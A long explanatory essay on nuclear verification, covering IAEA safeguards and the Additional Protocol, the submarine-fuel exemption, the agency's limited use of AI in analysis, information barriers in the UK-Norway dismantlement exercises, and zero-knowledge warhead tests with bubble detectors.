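In its first decades, the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. It knew that a state might run a separate secret programme, but saw no practical way to find one. Governments also rejected the idea of inspectors roaming their territory as an international police force. The 1991 discovery that Iraq had pursued a nuclear weapons programme in breach of its safeguards agreement made this focus on declared material hard to defend.

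The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it reports more about its nuclear activities, including research and manufacturing, and gives inspectors access to more places, usually on 24 hours' notice. Analysts compare these reports with inspection results, satellite images, trade records and scientific publications to judge the state as a whole.

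El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian account of the agency's results for 2025, shows how much the agency's conclusions depend on access. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, 138 also had Additional Protocols. For 75 of these, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had anything undeclared. Its conclusion was also limited to declared material for 32 states without the protocol. The agency drew no conclusion for 11 states with little or no nuclear activity, whose outdated agreements exempt them from most checks.

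Even the best safeguards result does not prove that a state is complying. The IAEA's safeguards glossary says that the agency seeks to provide "credible assurances" rather than absolute assurance, which it cannot provide.

The rules also do not require evidence that inspectors could hardly ever get. Under the model agreement, diversion includes taking material for "purposes unknown", so the agency need not trace missing plutonium to a bomb workshop. Its board can act when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This means a state cannot escape scrutiny simply by refusing access, and the agency does not have to treat the refusal as proof of a weapon.

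Iran's result for 2025 followed this pattern. The agency could not draw a conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The statement called the agency's inability to verify the highly enriched uranium both a proliferation concern and a matter of Iran's compliance.

### Different rules for different states

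The five nuclear-weapon states also admit IAEA inspectors, but on terms they largely set themselves. Under a voluntary-offer agreement, a government lists civilian plants and the agency selects some to inspect. The government may later withdraw material or a whole plant from safeguards. According to the IAEA glossary, these offers were meant partly to reassure non-nuclear-weapon states, whose companies feared that inspections would put them at a commercial disadvantage. These inspections are usually among the first the agency cuts when it is short of money.

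| | Non-nuclear-weapon states | India, Israel, Pakistan | Five nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Comprehensive, often with the Additional Protocol | Item-specific | Voluntary offer |
| What it covers | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Listed material, plants and equipment | Civilian plants that the state offers and the agency selects |
| What inspectors look for | Diversion, misuse of plants, undeclared material or activities | Diversion or misuse of the listed items | Withdrawal of material in ways the agreement does not allow |

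The agency's yearly conclusions reflect these terms. For the five nuclear-weapon states, it says only that safeguarded material in selected facilities remained in peaceful use or was withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow. This could be true even if the state were building new warheads at another facility. North Korea, the ninth nuclear-armed state, has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

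An Additional Protocol with a nuclear-weapon state contains only the measures the state accepts. The United States accepted the whole model text but kept the right to exclude activities of direct national-security significance. No safeguards agreement gives inspectors access to warheads, launch systems or nuclear command. The Trilateral Initiative, an attempt by Russia, the United States and the IAEA to verify material from dismantled weapons, ended in 2002 without any inspections.

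Any proposal to copy the IAEA for AI therefore has to specify which of its agreements it would follow. Safeguards for non-nuclear-weapon states give inspectors the right to look for what the state has not declared. Safeguards for nuclear-weapon states, which would be the closer precedent for checking human control, mostly verify that civilian plants are used for civilian purposes.

### What inspectors may see and whom they may tell

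INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and any other confidential information it learns. The agency may not share what it finds in one state with another. It may give specific information to its board of governors, which consists of member states, only as far as safeguards require, and to staff only if their duties call for it. It may publish a summary of a state's nuclear material only if the board approves and that state consents.

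These duties make it easier for states to admit inspectors, but they restrict who can check the result. A neighbouring government sees the agency's conclusion and perhaps a confidential report to the board, but not the camera recordings or laboratory results behind them, so it has to trust the agency's competence and independence.

If a state regards a plant's design information as particularly sensitive, it can have inspectors examine the drawings on its premises instead of sending them to the agency, as long as it keeps the drawings available for further examination. The agency learns what it needs to plan inspections without holding a copy in Vienna that someone could steal. The state can also reject an individual inspector and send escorts, provided that the escorts don't delay the inspection.

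The Additional Protocol adds managed access, which lets a state ask for limits on a visit to protect commercial secrets, information that could help others make weapons, or the safety and security of the site. The state might cover a machine, switch off a screen or keep inspectors to a particular route. The agency must still be able to answer the question that prompted the visit, such as whether a workshop holds undeclared uranium.

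Brazil and the agency reached a similar compromise in 2004, although Brazil has not accepted the Additional Protocol. Brazil did not want inspectors to see the design of its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at a plant in Resende. Inspectors accepted panels that hid the centrifuges but left the surrounding pipes, valves and connections visible. They could then track the uranium without learning how Brazil had built the rotors.

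Such shrouding works because what the inspector must verify is physically separate from the secret. The uranium leaves through a pipe, where the inspector can measure it. Shrouding would be less useful for a program in a command centre, because the inspector may need to examine the secret itself as evidence.

### The exemption for submarine fuel

Non-nuclear-weapon states may keep nuclear material for military uses such as submarine reactors out of normal inspections, because the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not nuclear propulsion. Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, a state can agree with the IAEA to suspend safeguards on material for a non-explosive military purpose. The state must report the total quantity and composition of this material and promise not to use it in weapons. Material that a supplier has restricted to peaceful use does not qualify. Safeguards resume when the material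 returns to civilian use.

The paragraph explicitly protects military secrets. The agency's consent concerns matters such as timing, procedures and reporting, and must not involve classified knowledge of the military activity. This leaves a gap in verification, because the agency aims to detect missing highly enriched uranium within one to three months, but a modern submarine can run for decades on the same fuel and spends much of that time where inspectors cannot follow.

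No state has yet concluded such an arrangement. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are discussing one with the agency, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Their plans differ in ways that affect verification. Australia is to receive its submarines through AUKUS, its 2021 pact with the United Kingdom and the United States. British and American naval reactors use weapon-grade uranium, and a single core holds many times the significant quantity of 25 kg, but Australia plans to receive the reactors sealed and not to make or reprocess the fuel. Brazil intends to use low-enriched uranium, which is much less suitable for weapons. But it enriches the uranium itself, so inspectors would have to follow the material through more stages, without the rights that the Additional Protocol provides. South Korea plans to import uranium enriched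 to no more than 20% and manufacture the fuel at home.

China has protested most about Australia, repeatedly putting AUKUS on the agenda of the agency's board, and in November 2026 it extended its objections to South Korea. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, argued that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel, rather than leave it to technical talks between the agency and Seoul. He called US cooperation with South Korea the second case, after AUKUS, of a transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes.

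The AUKUS governments reply that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the treaty permits transfers of nuclear material at any level of enrichment, provided the material is not for weapons. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) defends each state's right to negotiate with the agency directly and in confidence. It also promises that Australia's arrangement will go to the agency's board "for appropriate action".

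The AUKUS governments have the better legal case on the negotiations, since paragraph 14 describes an arrangement between one state and the agency. But the paragraph does not specify whether the board must approve the result, and "appropriate action" could mean anything from a vote to taking note. China's complaint points to a real difficulty, even though its rivalry with all three governments gives it a motive to object. The first arrangement will become the precedent for every later one, and other states will have to rely on terms they did not help to negotiate and may not see in full.

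South Korea, at least, has a practical reason to satisfy the inspectors. An official in Seoul told the *Korea JoongAng Daily* that the United States would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the agency went badly. The official said the main challenge was to let the agency verify that no material goes missing while protecting military secrets. At the first technical meeting, in October 2026, the agency suggested that South Korea consider "possible transparency measures", which would mean showing more than the paragraph requires.

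### AI in the agency's own analysis

The agency already uses AI to pick out open-source information that may matter to safeguards and to help review surveillance footage, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of a workshop in January 2025. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, adds that the agency applies machine learning to satellite images and scientific publications to check whether states' declarations are complete. The agency has footage from nearly 1,400 cameras to review, and a program can discard the hours in which nothing happens and leave unusual movements for an inspector to examine.

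According to the workshop summary, AI cannot replace inspectors and analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions, and humans must keep control of the process and its findings. This limit resembles the promises governments have made about nuclear weapons and has a similar weakness. A program that only sorts the evidence still influences the conclusion, because an analyst may never look at what it ranks last.

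Confidentiality makes such programs harder to build. The agency must protect recordings from inside a plant, so it cannot simply send them to an outside company to train a model. Useful examples are also scarce, since few recordings show a diversion. The experts at the workshop suggested using artificial training data and models that can learn a task from very few labelled images, though they wanted the agency to test how well the artificial data worked in real conditions. They also mentioned that the agency's computing equipment and budget are limited.

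Explainability is the other main obstacle. An accusation of diversion can end up before the UN Security Council, and the accused government will ask how the agency reached its conclusion. Inspectors can show a broken seal or repeat a measurement, but a score from a model whose workings nobody can fully explain is much harder to defend. Language models may also produce plausible but false answers, which the workshop summary treats as a persistent problem. The summary recommends checking their output throughout and considering smaller, more transparent models for tasks such as sorting documents.

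Others can also use AI against the agency. The Oak Ridge report warns of faked information, including manipulated satellite images. When inspectors cannot enter a site, analysts who must rely on commercial images have few ways to check them on the ground.

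## Information barriers and the UK-Norway experiment

Brazil could hide its centrifuges behind panels because inspectors could measure the uranium as it left through a pipe. A nuclear warhead has no similar output to measure. The radiation that reveals its plutonium also gives clues to the plutonium's mass and composition, which the owner keeps secret. An information barrier is equipment that measures such an object and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

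Engineers have built several of these devices since the 1990s, but inspectors have not yet used one to check a warhead under a treaty. Detecting plutonium behind a barrier is fairly easy, but building a device that the host will allow near a warhead and the inspector will trust is much harder.

### Counting warheads under covers

The simplest barrier is a cover with no electronics. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, and New START of 2010 limited the number of warheads on long-range missiles. Under New START, inspectors at a missile base received a list of how many warheads each missile carried and chose one missile to check. The host's crew opened the front of the missile and put a cover over each re-entry vehicle, the cone that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. By counting the covered objects, the inspectors learned the number of warheads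 without seeing their shapes. If the host declared an object non-nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

A dummy under a cover would have looked the same as a warhead. This hardly mattered, because the treaties set upper limits and a dummy would have counted toward the host's.

The treaties also covered only part of each arsenal. New START counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles and bombers that carry them (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2017). Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that the treaty left out stored, tactical and retired warheads. The United States and Russia reported a combined 2,893 deployed warheads in their last data exchange.

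Dismantlement reverses the host's incentive, because a state that has promised to destroy ten warheads gains by handing over ten convincing dummies and keeping the real ones. Inspectors therefore need evidence of what is under the cover.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 Russia, the United States and the IAEA began to design a system for placing plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons under permanent inspection. Much of this material was still in classified forms, such as weapon components, but the agency had developed its normal safeguards for civilian material. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea presents the six-year effort as a starting point for anyone who has to verify warhead dismantlement.

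The partners in the Trilateral Initiative agreed on three attributes of plutonium to measure: its presence, its isotopic composition and its mass. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes how all three would be measured behind an information barrier.

Such a system needs two detectors. A gamma-ray detector identifies plutonium by the energies of the rays it emits and gives the ratio of the two main isotopes, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. A neutron counter picks up neutrons that come mostly from plutonium-240, which gives the mass of that isotope. If m is the mass of plutonium-240 and R is the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, then, leaving out minor isotopes,

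total plutonium = m(1 + R)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neutron counter finds 0.25 kg of plutonium-240 and the gamma-ray detector finds a ratio of 15, which gives a total of 4 kg of plutonium. If the parties have agreed on a minimum mass of 2 kg and a minimum ratio of 10, the computer displays a pass for both. The inspector learns that the container holds more than 2 kg of plutonium above the agreed grade, but never sees the measurements or the total.

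Under the Trilateral plan, the agency would then seal the container and monitor it until it reached a conversion plant. Inspectors would test it again at the entrance. The host would turn the secret component into an unclassified form inside a "black box", an area that inspectors could not enter. Inspectors would test the material once more when it came out.

The agency never carried out such an inspection. According to Shea, elections brought new leaders to power in both countries, and their administrations decided to end the effort, "call it a success, and walk away". They did so even though the 2000 NPT Review Conference had called for the work to be completed. The partners had also not agreed on how the IAEA could confirm that the measuring instruments were trustworthy. Even if both governments had wanted to continue, they would have had to resolve this before the first inspection.

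Some of the work survived. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement drafted for the initiative could still be the basis for agreements between the IAEA and nuclear-weapon states. Scientists also kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

### Norway plays the nuclear power

Two nuclear-weapon states had led the Trilateral Initiative. In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began to study whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantlement of another state's warheads. In *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), their paper for that year's NPT Review Conference, the two governments say that no nuclear-weapon state had tried to work on this with a non-nuclear-weapon state before. Four Norwegian laboratories took part, along with the British defence ministry and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which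 builds and maintains British warheads. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation in London that studies verification, observed the work.

The United Kingdom and Norway practised on a fictional treaty. The "Kingdom of Torland" had promised to dismantle its last ten nuclear weapons, gravity bombs of the "Odin" class, and had invited the non-nuclear "Republic of Luvania" to watch the dismantlement of one of them. Norway played Torland and the United Kingdom played Luvania. Reversing their real roles and using a site in Norway kept any real weapons complex out of the exercise, which reduced the risk that either government would breach Article I or II of the NPT. The planners assembled the fictional laboratory from generic elements that any weapons complex might contain. Inside the bomb, cobalt-60, a common radioactive source, stood in for plutonium.

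British inspectors first visited in December 2008 to learn the layout and agree on procedures. They returned in June 2009 for a dismantlement that lasted several days. Before each trip into the high-security area, they gave up phones and watches, passed through a metal detector and received numbered notepads, which the hosts read afterwards. Norwegian staff operated all the instruments while the inspectors watched.

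The inspectors could not watch the hosts take the bomb apart, so they tried to establish that the hosts could not have secretly diverted the radioactive core. They first swept the empty room with gamma and neutron detectors and sealed places through which material could leave. They then used the information barrier to confirm that the closed container gave off the agreed radiation. After each stage of dismantlement, they did the same for the container that the hosts said held the core. They checked every other container with ordinary detectors and let it leave only if they detected no radioactivity. At the end they swept the room again.

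The hosts supplied the seals and could have kept duplicates, so the inspectors mixed glitter into an adhesive, put some on each seal and photographed the random pattern. Later they photographed each seal again and flicked between the two images on a screen, where any difference would show up as movement.

The barrier gave a green light all four times. The inspectors reported a "high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had moved through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had revealed nothing sensitive. But Norway and the United Kingdom also report that some seals peeled off painted walls and that the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. Covers over the dismantlement tools could have hidden a shielded container. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts also noticed that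 individually harmless answers can become sensitive when combined.

### A less helpful host

In December 2010 the two countries played their real-life roles in an exercise at an AWE site, in a low-security building that staff had fitted out to resemble part of a weapons complex. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to wait for requests instead of offering help. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's official report (2012), the inspectors had their own duty to avoid learning anything that could help spread nuclear weapons.

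The Norwegian inspectors expected drawings of the building and a full briefing, but the hosts provided neither because they considered the layout part of the site's physical protection. Safety rules for explosives and radiation limited each visit to 75 minutes and four people, according to NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (2012), a report from one of the Norwegian laboratories. NORSAR adds that the hosts wanted these limits partly because small groups are easier to control. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes applied to time in the room with the container, but the hosts counted from the door of the building. As a result, the inspectors spent much of the time changing into protective clothing.

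The inspectors saw the container, and one of them could approach it to check the seals. But they could not identify the routes material might take out of the building. The hosts would not explain how the container was made, so the inspectors could not judge how easily someone could defeat a seal or fool a radiation detector. They left without a workable plan for future inspections.

The planners had expected this and counted the exercise as a success, because they wanted to see how strict security affects an inspection. The techniques were much the same as in 2009, and the later inspectors failed mainly because the host shared less, which suggests that the "high degree of confidence" of 2009 depended on the host's openness. The later inspectors saw nothing to suggest that the host was cheating, so obstruction was again a poor guide to guilt.

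### The jointly built barrier

The barrier has two parts, a germanium detector and an electronic unit. The detector records the energies of incoming gamma rays, and the unit's software checks whether they match the declared material. A green light means they match, and a red light means the material is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes the data. Both countries built a prototype from the same design, using ordinary commercial components, and each unit runs on a battery.

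The first version recognised only cobalt-60, whose gamma rays are easy to identify. Plutonium is harder to identify because its useful gamma rays lie close together in energy and the software has to separate them. A host may regard the exact ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in its warheads as secret, so the designers chose to test whether the ratio exceeds an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a follow-up paper by the two governments, gives no figure for the threshold. By a common definition, weapon-grade plutonium contains less than 7% plutonium-240, which corresponds to a ratio of at least about 13.

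In autumn 2012 the team tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and had a range of isotopic ratios. The team improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. By 2015 the barrier could confirm weapon-grade plutonium in a laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom call it a research tool and say that a real inspection would differ because nobody would know the isotopic ratio in advance to check the result against.

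A later analysis supports their caution. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, returned to the project's gamma-ray data. They found some discrepancies in how the software fits peaks and thought its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also examined whether other radioactive sources placed nearby could spoil the result. Their findings were preliminary, but a host controls the measurement room and could exploit such a weakness.

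The barrier also had no test for mass, because inspectors can only confirm what the host has declared, and Torland had declared no mass. A small piece of weapon-grade plutonium could therefore produce the same green light as a complete warhead core if it was radioactive enough for the detector.

### Authentication and certification

A coloured light is useful only if both sides trust the device that produces it. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* defines two kinds of assurance. Certification satisfies the host that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and will not reveal secrets. Authentication gives the inspector confidence that the data are correct and complete. Both require experts to show that the device does everything the parties agreed on and nothing else.

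The checks begin before anyone builds the device. The parties list every function it may have, then compare the circuit diagram with these requirements, the layout of the circuit board with the diagram, and the finished board with the layout. Each stage that passes becomes the reference for the next. The parties check the software the same way, comparing the source code with the requirements and the compiled program with the source code.

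On later visits, inspectors can check the program faster by computing its hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole program, and comparing it with the hash of the approved copy. An altered program would almost certainly produce a different hash. The earlier comparisons are much less certain, because two experts can read the same code and miss the same hidden function. Brotz notes that the tools needed for many of these steps are still being researched or do not exist.

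The UK-Norway team wrote its software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but an inspector who approves the Ada version must also trust the compiler that translates it for the machine. Assembly code is harder to read but needs far less translation.

The inspectors can also test the finished device on samples they trust. PNNL, an American national laboratory, lists this as a method of authentication, along with examining the hardware and software and selecting them at random. Testing alone cannot rule out a hidden switch that changes the result only when the host wants it to.

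Random selection makes such a switch risky to install. Suppose that the host supplies ten identical units. The inspectors draw one for the measurement and four to take home and dismantle. The host does not know in advance which units they will draw, so it has to decide how many to rig:

| Rigged units out of 10 | Inspectors take a rigged unit home | Host gets a rigged unit into use undetected |
|---|---|---|
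| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The host's best chance of getting a false green light on one measurement is one in nine, and the attempt would carry a two-in-three risk of exposure. To pass off a dummy in the 2009 exercise, the host would have needed four false green lights. With a fresh batch of ten before each measurement, its chance of getting all four would be about 1 in 6,600.

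These figures assume that the inspectors would recognise a rigged unit when they took it apart, which may be the weakest part of the method. Kowitt and colleagues point out that a modern chip can contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. If a host can hide its switch among these components, it can rig all ten units, so selecting units at random does not help.

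### Why the two aims conflict

MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, call the demands on such a measurement "seemingly contradictory" because it must release no classified information, yet the inspectors must believe it. A host can protect its secrets by supplying and operating the equipment itself, but this also lets the host fake the result.

The conflict is sharpest over who handles the device last. Brotz treats equipment as belonging to the last party that had sole control of it, even if that party bought it in a shop. An inspector who has just examined a unit could have planted a transmitter, so the host wants to check it again. But once the host has had it alone, the inspector can no longer be sure of it. Random selection helps with this too, because the inspectors can examine identical units and never need to touch the one that goes into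 the secret area.

In the UK-Norway design, inspectors could examine every module after the measurement except the one that processes the data, because traces of the secret readings might remain in its memory. That module is also where a host would be most likely to hide a way to produce a false green light.

Even an honest light can leak. If inspectors could adjust the threshold between measurements, each answer would halve the range in which the secret ratio might lie, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. The parties therefore have to fix the threshold beforehand. Random measurement errors cause a subtler leak. If the true ratio is x, the threshold T and the typical error σ, and the errors follow a normal distribution Φ, the chance of a green light is

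P(green) = Φ((x − T)/σ)

An inspector who saw 84 green lights in 100 repeated measurements could work out that x was about one σ above the threshold. The host therefore has good reason to allow only a few measurements, even though more would make the inspector more certain of the result.

Britain and Norway addressed the conflict mainly through joint design. Engineers from both countries agreed on each component and on the code, so neither had to accept the other's finished product. *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), a joint American and British study of programmable chips published by Sandia National Laboratories, explains that one party generally starts with more confidence in the equipment and the other has to catch up before using it. Joint design narrows that initial gap but does not protect the device afterwards. In the 2009 exercise, the two teams only pretended to authenticate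 and certify their equipment.

Others have since tried to make the device itself easier to trust. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a concept in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving a whole measuring system random inputs and looking for differences in its responses that would point to tampering. This would test many components at once.

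Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier without a computer. It has about 500 resistors, transistors and other parts, and only 15 handle the raw signal. The parts are large enough to X-ray or cut open. The barrier counts neutrons that pass through an object at agreed energies and displays the count on a row of lights. At PNNL, they used it to tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. They acknowledge that someone could still swap a part at the factory or in transit, and that they have not dealt with the detector, the cables or the power supply. The approach suits measurements simple enough to make with about 500 parts, which rules out most tasks that need software.

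### What the non-nuclear side could conclude

The 2009 exercise shows how much a non-nuclear inspector might learn from a cooperative host. The table covers a hypothetical version of the exercise with real plutonium in place of the cobalt.

| What the host claims | Evidence the inspectors had | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The container holds the declared material | A green light | Nobody had rigged the device or placed another source nearby |
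| No material left by another route | Sweeps, seals, checks of other containers | No shielded container was under the covered tools |
| The item is the same from start to finish | Glitter seals and photographs | Nobody had found a way round the seals |
| The item is an Odin warhead | Serial numbers, an edited history, a look at the casing | Almost everything |

Norway and the United Kingdom call the gap in the last row the "initialization problem". A barrier can show that an object has properties expected of a warhead, but other objects may have them too. Documents help only a little, because the host writes them. The two governments believed that inspectors could follow an item through dismantlement with high confidence once the technology had matured, but they had no technical way to establish that the item was a warhead in the first place.

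Where and how inspectors first encounter the warhead could supply some of the missing evidence. Kowitt and colleagues mention taking a reference item from a deployed weapon chosen at random, since a state that relies on its missiles is unlikely to arm them with dummies. START and New START inspections gave access to deployed missiles, so an inspector could in principle choose a covered warhead at the base and follow it to the dismantlement plant. But only American and Russian inspectors had that access, so a non-nuclear state would have to negotiate it or rely on someone else's word.

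The two governments also learned to separate trust from confidence. Researchers at King's College London, who worked with them, define confidence as a judgement based on evidence and trust as a belief about the other side's intentions. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that inspectors may mistake one for the other. The teams grew friendlier during the 2009 exercise, and the inspectors praised their hosts' cooperation as "exemplary", but a host planning to cheat would also have good reason to be friendly and cooperative.

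### More states join

In December 2011 the United Kingdom and Norway invited experts from 12 non-nuclear-weapon states and the United States to London to discuss their results. The participants widely accepted that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development. Several thought inspectors would gain more confidence from a system that covered more of a weapon's life than just its dismantlement. From 2013 the initiative and King's College ran six exercises for students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

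Sweden and the United States later joined the United Kingdom and Norway in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. In 2017 the four countries rehearsed a multilateral inspection at a British air base, in an exercise called LETTERPRESS. A multilateral inspection raises a difficulty that a two-country one does not, because an American inspector may lawfully know things about warheads that a Swedish or Norwegian colleague on the same team may not. The team can therefore share only what its non-nuclear members are allowed to see. The exercise dealt more with inspection procedures than with authenticating equipment.

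The United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) in 2014. It has more than 25 member states. In 2019, France and Germany organised an exercise for the partnership at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, where an international team monitored a simulated dismantlement. They held another exercise in 2022. These exercises gave many more non-nuclear states practice in following an item through dismantlement, the task that the British and Norwegians had thought most suitable for such states. Russia and China are not members, so the partnership's procedures remain untested with the two nuclear-weapon states that Western inspectors would most want to visit.

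## Zero-knowledge tests of nuclear warheads

An information barrier records a warhead's secret radiation data and then has to hide them from the inspector. Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton University and Boaz Barak of Microsoft Research designed a test to avoid recording the secret data at all. The host preloads the detectors with part of a count that both sides agreed on in advance, and the measurement adds the rest. The inspector then reads the total, which differs from the agreed count if the warhead is fake.

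Zero-knowledge tests of warheads borrow an idea from cryptography. A zero-knowledge protocol convinces an inspector that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers invented these protocols in the 1980s for mathematical claims, and in principle they work for any computation, including the training of an AI model. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds each pair equal, so he is fairly confident that the tenth is equal too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets.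 If Bob counts the same total in both, the bags held the same number, but he cannot tell how many marbles came from the bags.

A zero-knowledge warhead inspection compares the declared warhead with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. The UK-Norway information barrier instead checked for agreed attributes, such as a minimum ratio of plutonium isotopes. Glaser and colleagues object that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which fakes will pass. It is much harder to build a fake that matches a reference warhead from any angle the inspector chooses.

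### Filling a detector to a known total

The practical version of the test counts bubbles instead of marbles. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, proposes glass tubes of gel that contain tiny droplets of a superheated liquid. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel so that it can be counted later. The tubes contain no electronics that the host could tamper with or the inspector could use to spy.

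Suppose that a tube with nothing in front of it would collect 5,000 bubbles during the agreed exposure. A genuine warhead blocks many of the neutrons, so behind it the tube would collect only 2,000. That number is secret, because many such numbers together form an X-ray-like image of the warhead. Before the inspection, the host therefore exposes the tube to neutrons in private until it holds about 3,000 bubbles. The inspector sees only the final count:

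3,000 (preload) + 2,000 (genuine warhead) = 5,000

Neutrons arrive independently and at random, so the count will rarely be exactly 5,000. The typical error is the square root of the expected count, or about 71. A fake that lets through only 1,700 neutrons would leave the tube with about 4,700 bubbles, which is 300 too few, or 4.2 times the typical error. The count for a genuine warhead would fall that far short about once in 90,000 measurements.

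The noise must not carry information either. If the host could put in exactly 3,000 bubbles each time, only the warhead's 2,000 would vary, and the typical error would be 45 instead of 71. An inspector who saw enough results could calculate the secret number from their scatter. The host avoids this by making the preload with neutrons too, so it has the same kind of randomness as the measurement.

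A real inspection would use many tubes. Glaser and colleagues ran a computer simulation of 367 tubes in which lead replaced the tungsten rings of an unclassified test object. They set the test to reject 5% of genuine items, which inspectors would then retest. At that setting, data from 60 to 65 tubes were enough to detect the lead version more than 99% of the time.

### Why a tailored preload fails

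A host with a fake could try to adjust the preload. If the fake lets through 1,700 neutrons, a preload of 3,300 brings the total back to 5,000. The protocol prevents this by having the host prepare the tubes first and then letting the inspector decide which preload goes with which object.

| | Preload of 3,000 | Preload of 3,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead (adds 2,000) | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| Fake (adds 1,700) | 4,700 | 5,000 |

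If the inspector tosses a coin, the host has a 50% chance that both objects get the preload made for them. Otherwise one total is 300 too high and the other 300 too low. Matching both preloads to the fake would not help, because the reference would then show 5,300. The host could also compromise on 3,150 for both, so that each total is only about two typical errors from 5,000. Repeated measurements would also expose this. Over four measurements, the deviation adds up to 600 while the typical error only doubles to 141, so the fake's total is again off by more than four typical errors.

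With a fresh coin toss and fresh preloads each time, a host who tailors them escapes five rounds in a row with a chance of 1 in 32. Testing many items together works faster. Suppose that there are n items, including the reference, and that all the others are fakes. The host needs the one honest preload to land on the reference, which happens with a probability of 1/n. If it lands anywhere else, two items have the wrong preload, and the host escapes only if the measurement misses this. Let β be the highest probability of such a miss. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, show that the host's chance of escape is then at most

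1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

For ten items and a β of 10%, this comes to 19%, which they think may be enough to deter a host. The table extends their example to other numbers of items and to repeated rounds.

| Items, including the reference | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| 10 | 19% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| 26 | 13% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

In a single round, a cheating host's chance of escaping detection never drops below β, the probability that the measurement misses a fake, however many items the host presents. A large inspection therefore still needs a sensitive measurement or a second round. With a perfect measurement, a host who hid one fake among 25 declared warheads would face a 96% chance of exposure, according to *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

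Repeating a zero-knowledge test takes much longer with warheads than with computers. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues expect each measurement to take tens of minutes to hours and doubt that inspectors could make many more than a few tens per object. They also worry about how governments would interpret a negative result. If the test rejects 5% of genuine items, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 25 genuine warheads will fail at first. A retest would usually clear it, but by then one government might already have accused the other of cheating.

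### The 2016 experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the comparison at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In place of a warhead, they used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, arranged in a pattern under an aluminium hood. A generator sent fast neutrons (14 million electronvolts) through the cubes towards a row of seven bubble detectors about 110 cm from the source.

The team first took ten radiographs of the reference pattern to work out the preloads. They limited each exposure to about four minutes, which would have produced about 120 bubbles with nothing in the way, because bubbles in a fuller tube hide one another in photographs. To get better statistics, they added up ten runs for each pattern, which raised the agreed total to 1,191 bubbles. They then inspected an identical pattern and four fakes.

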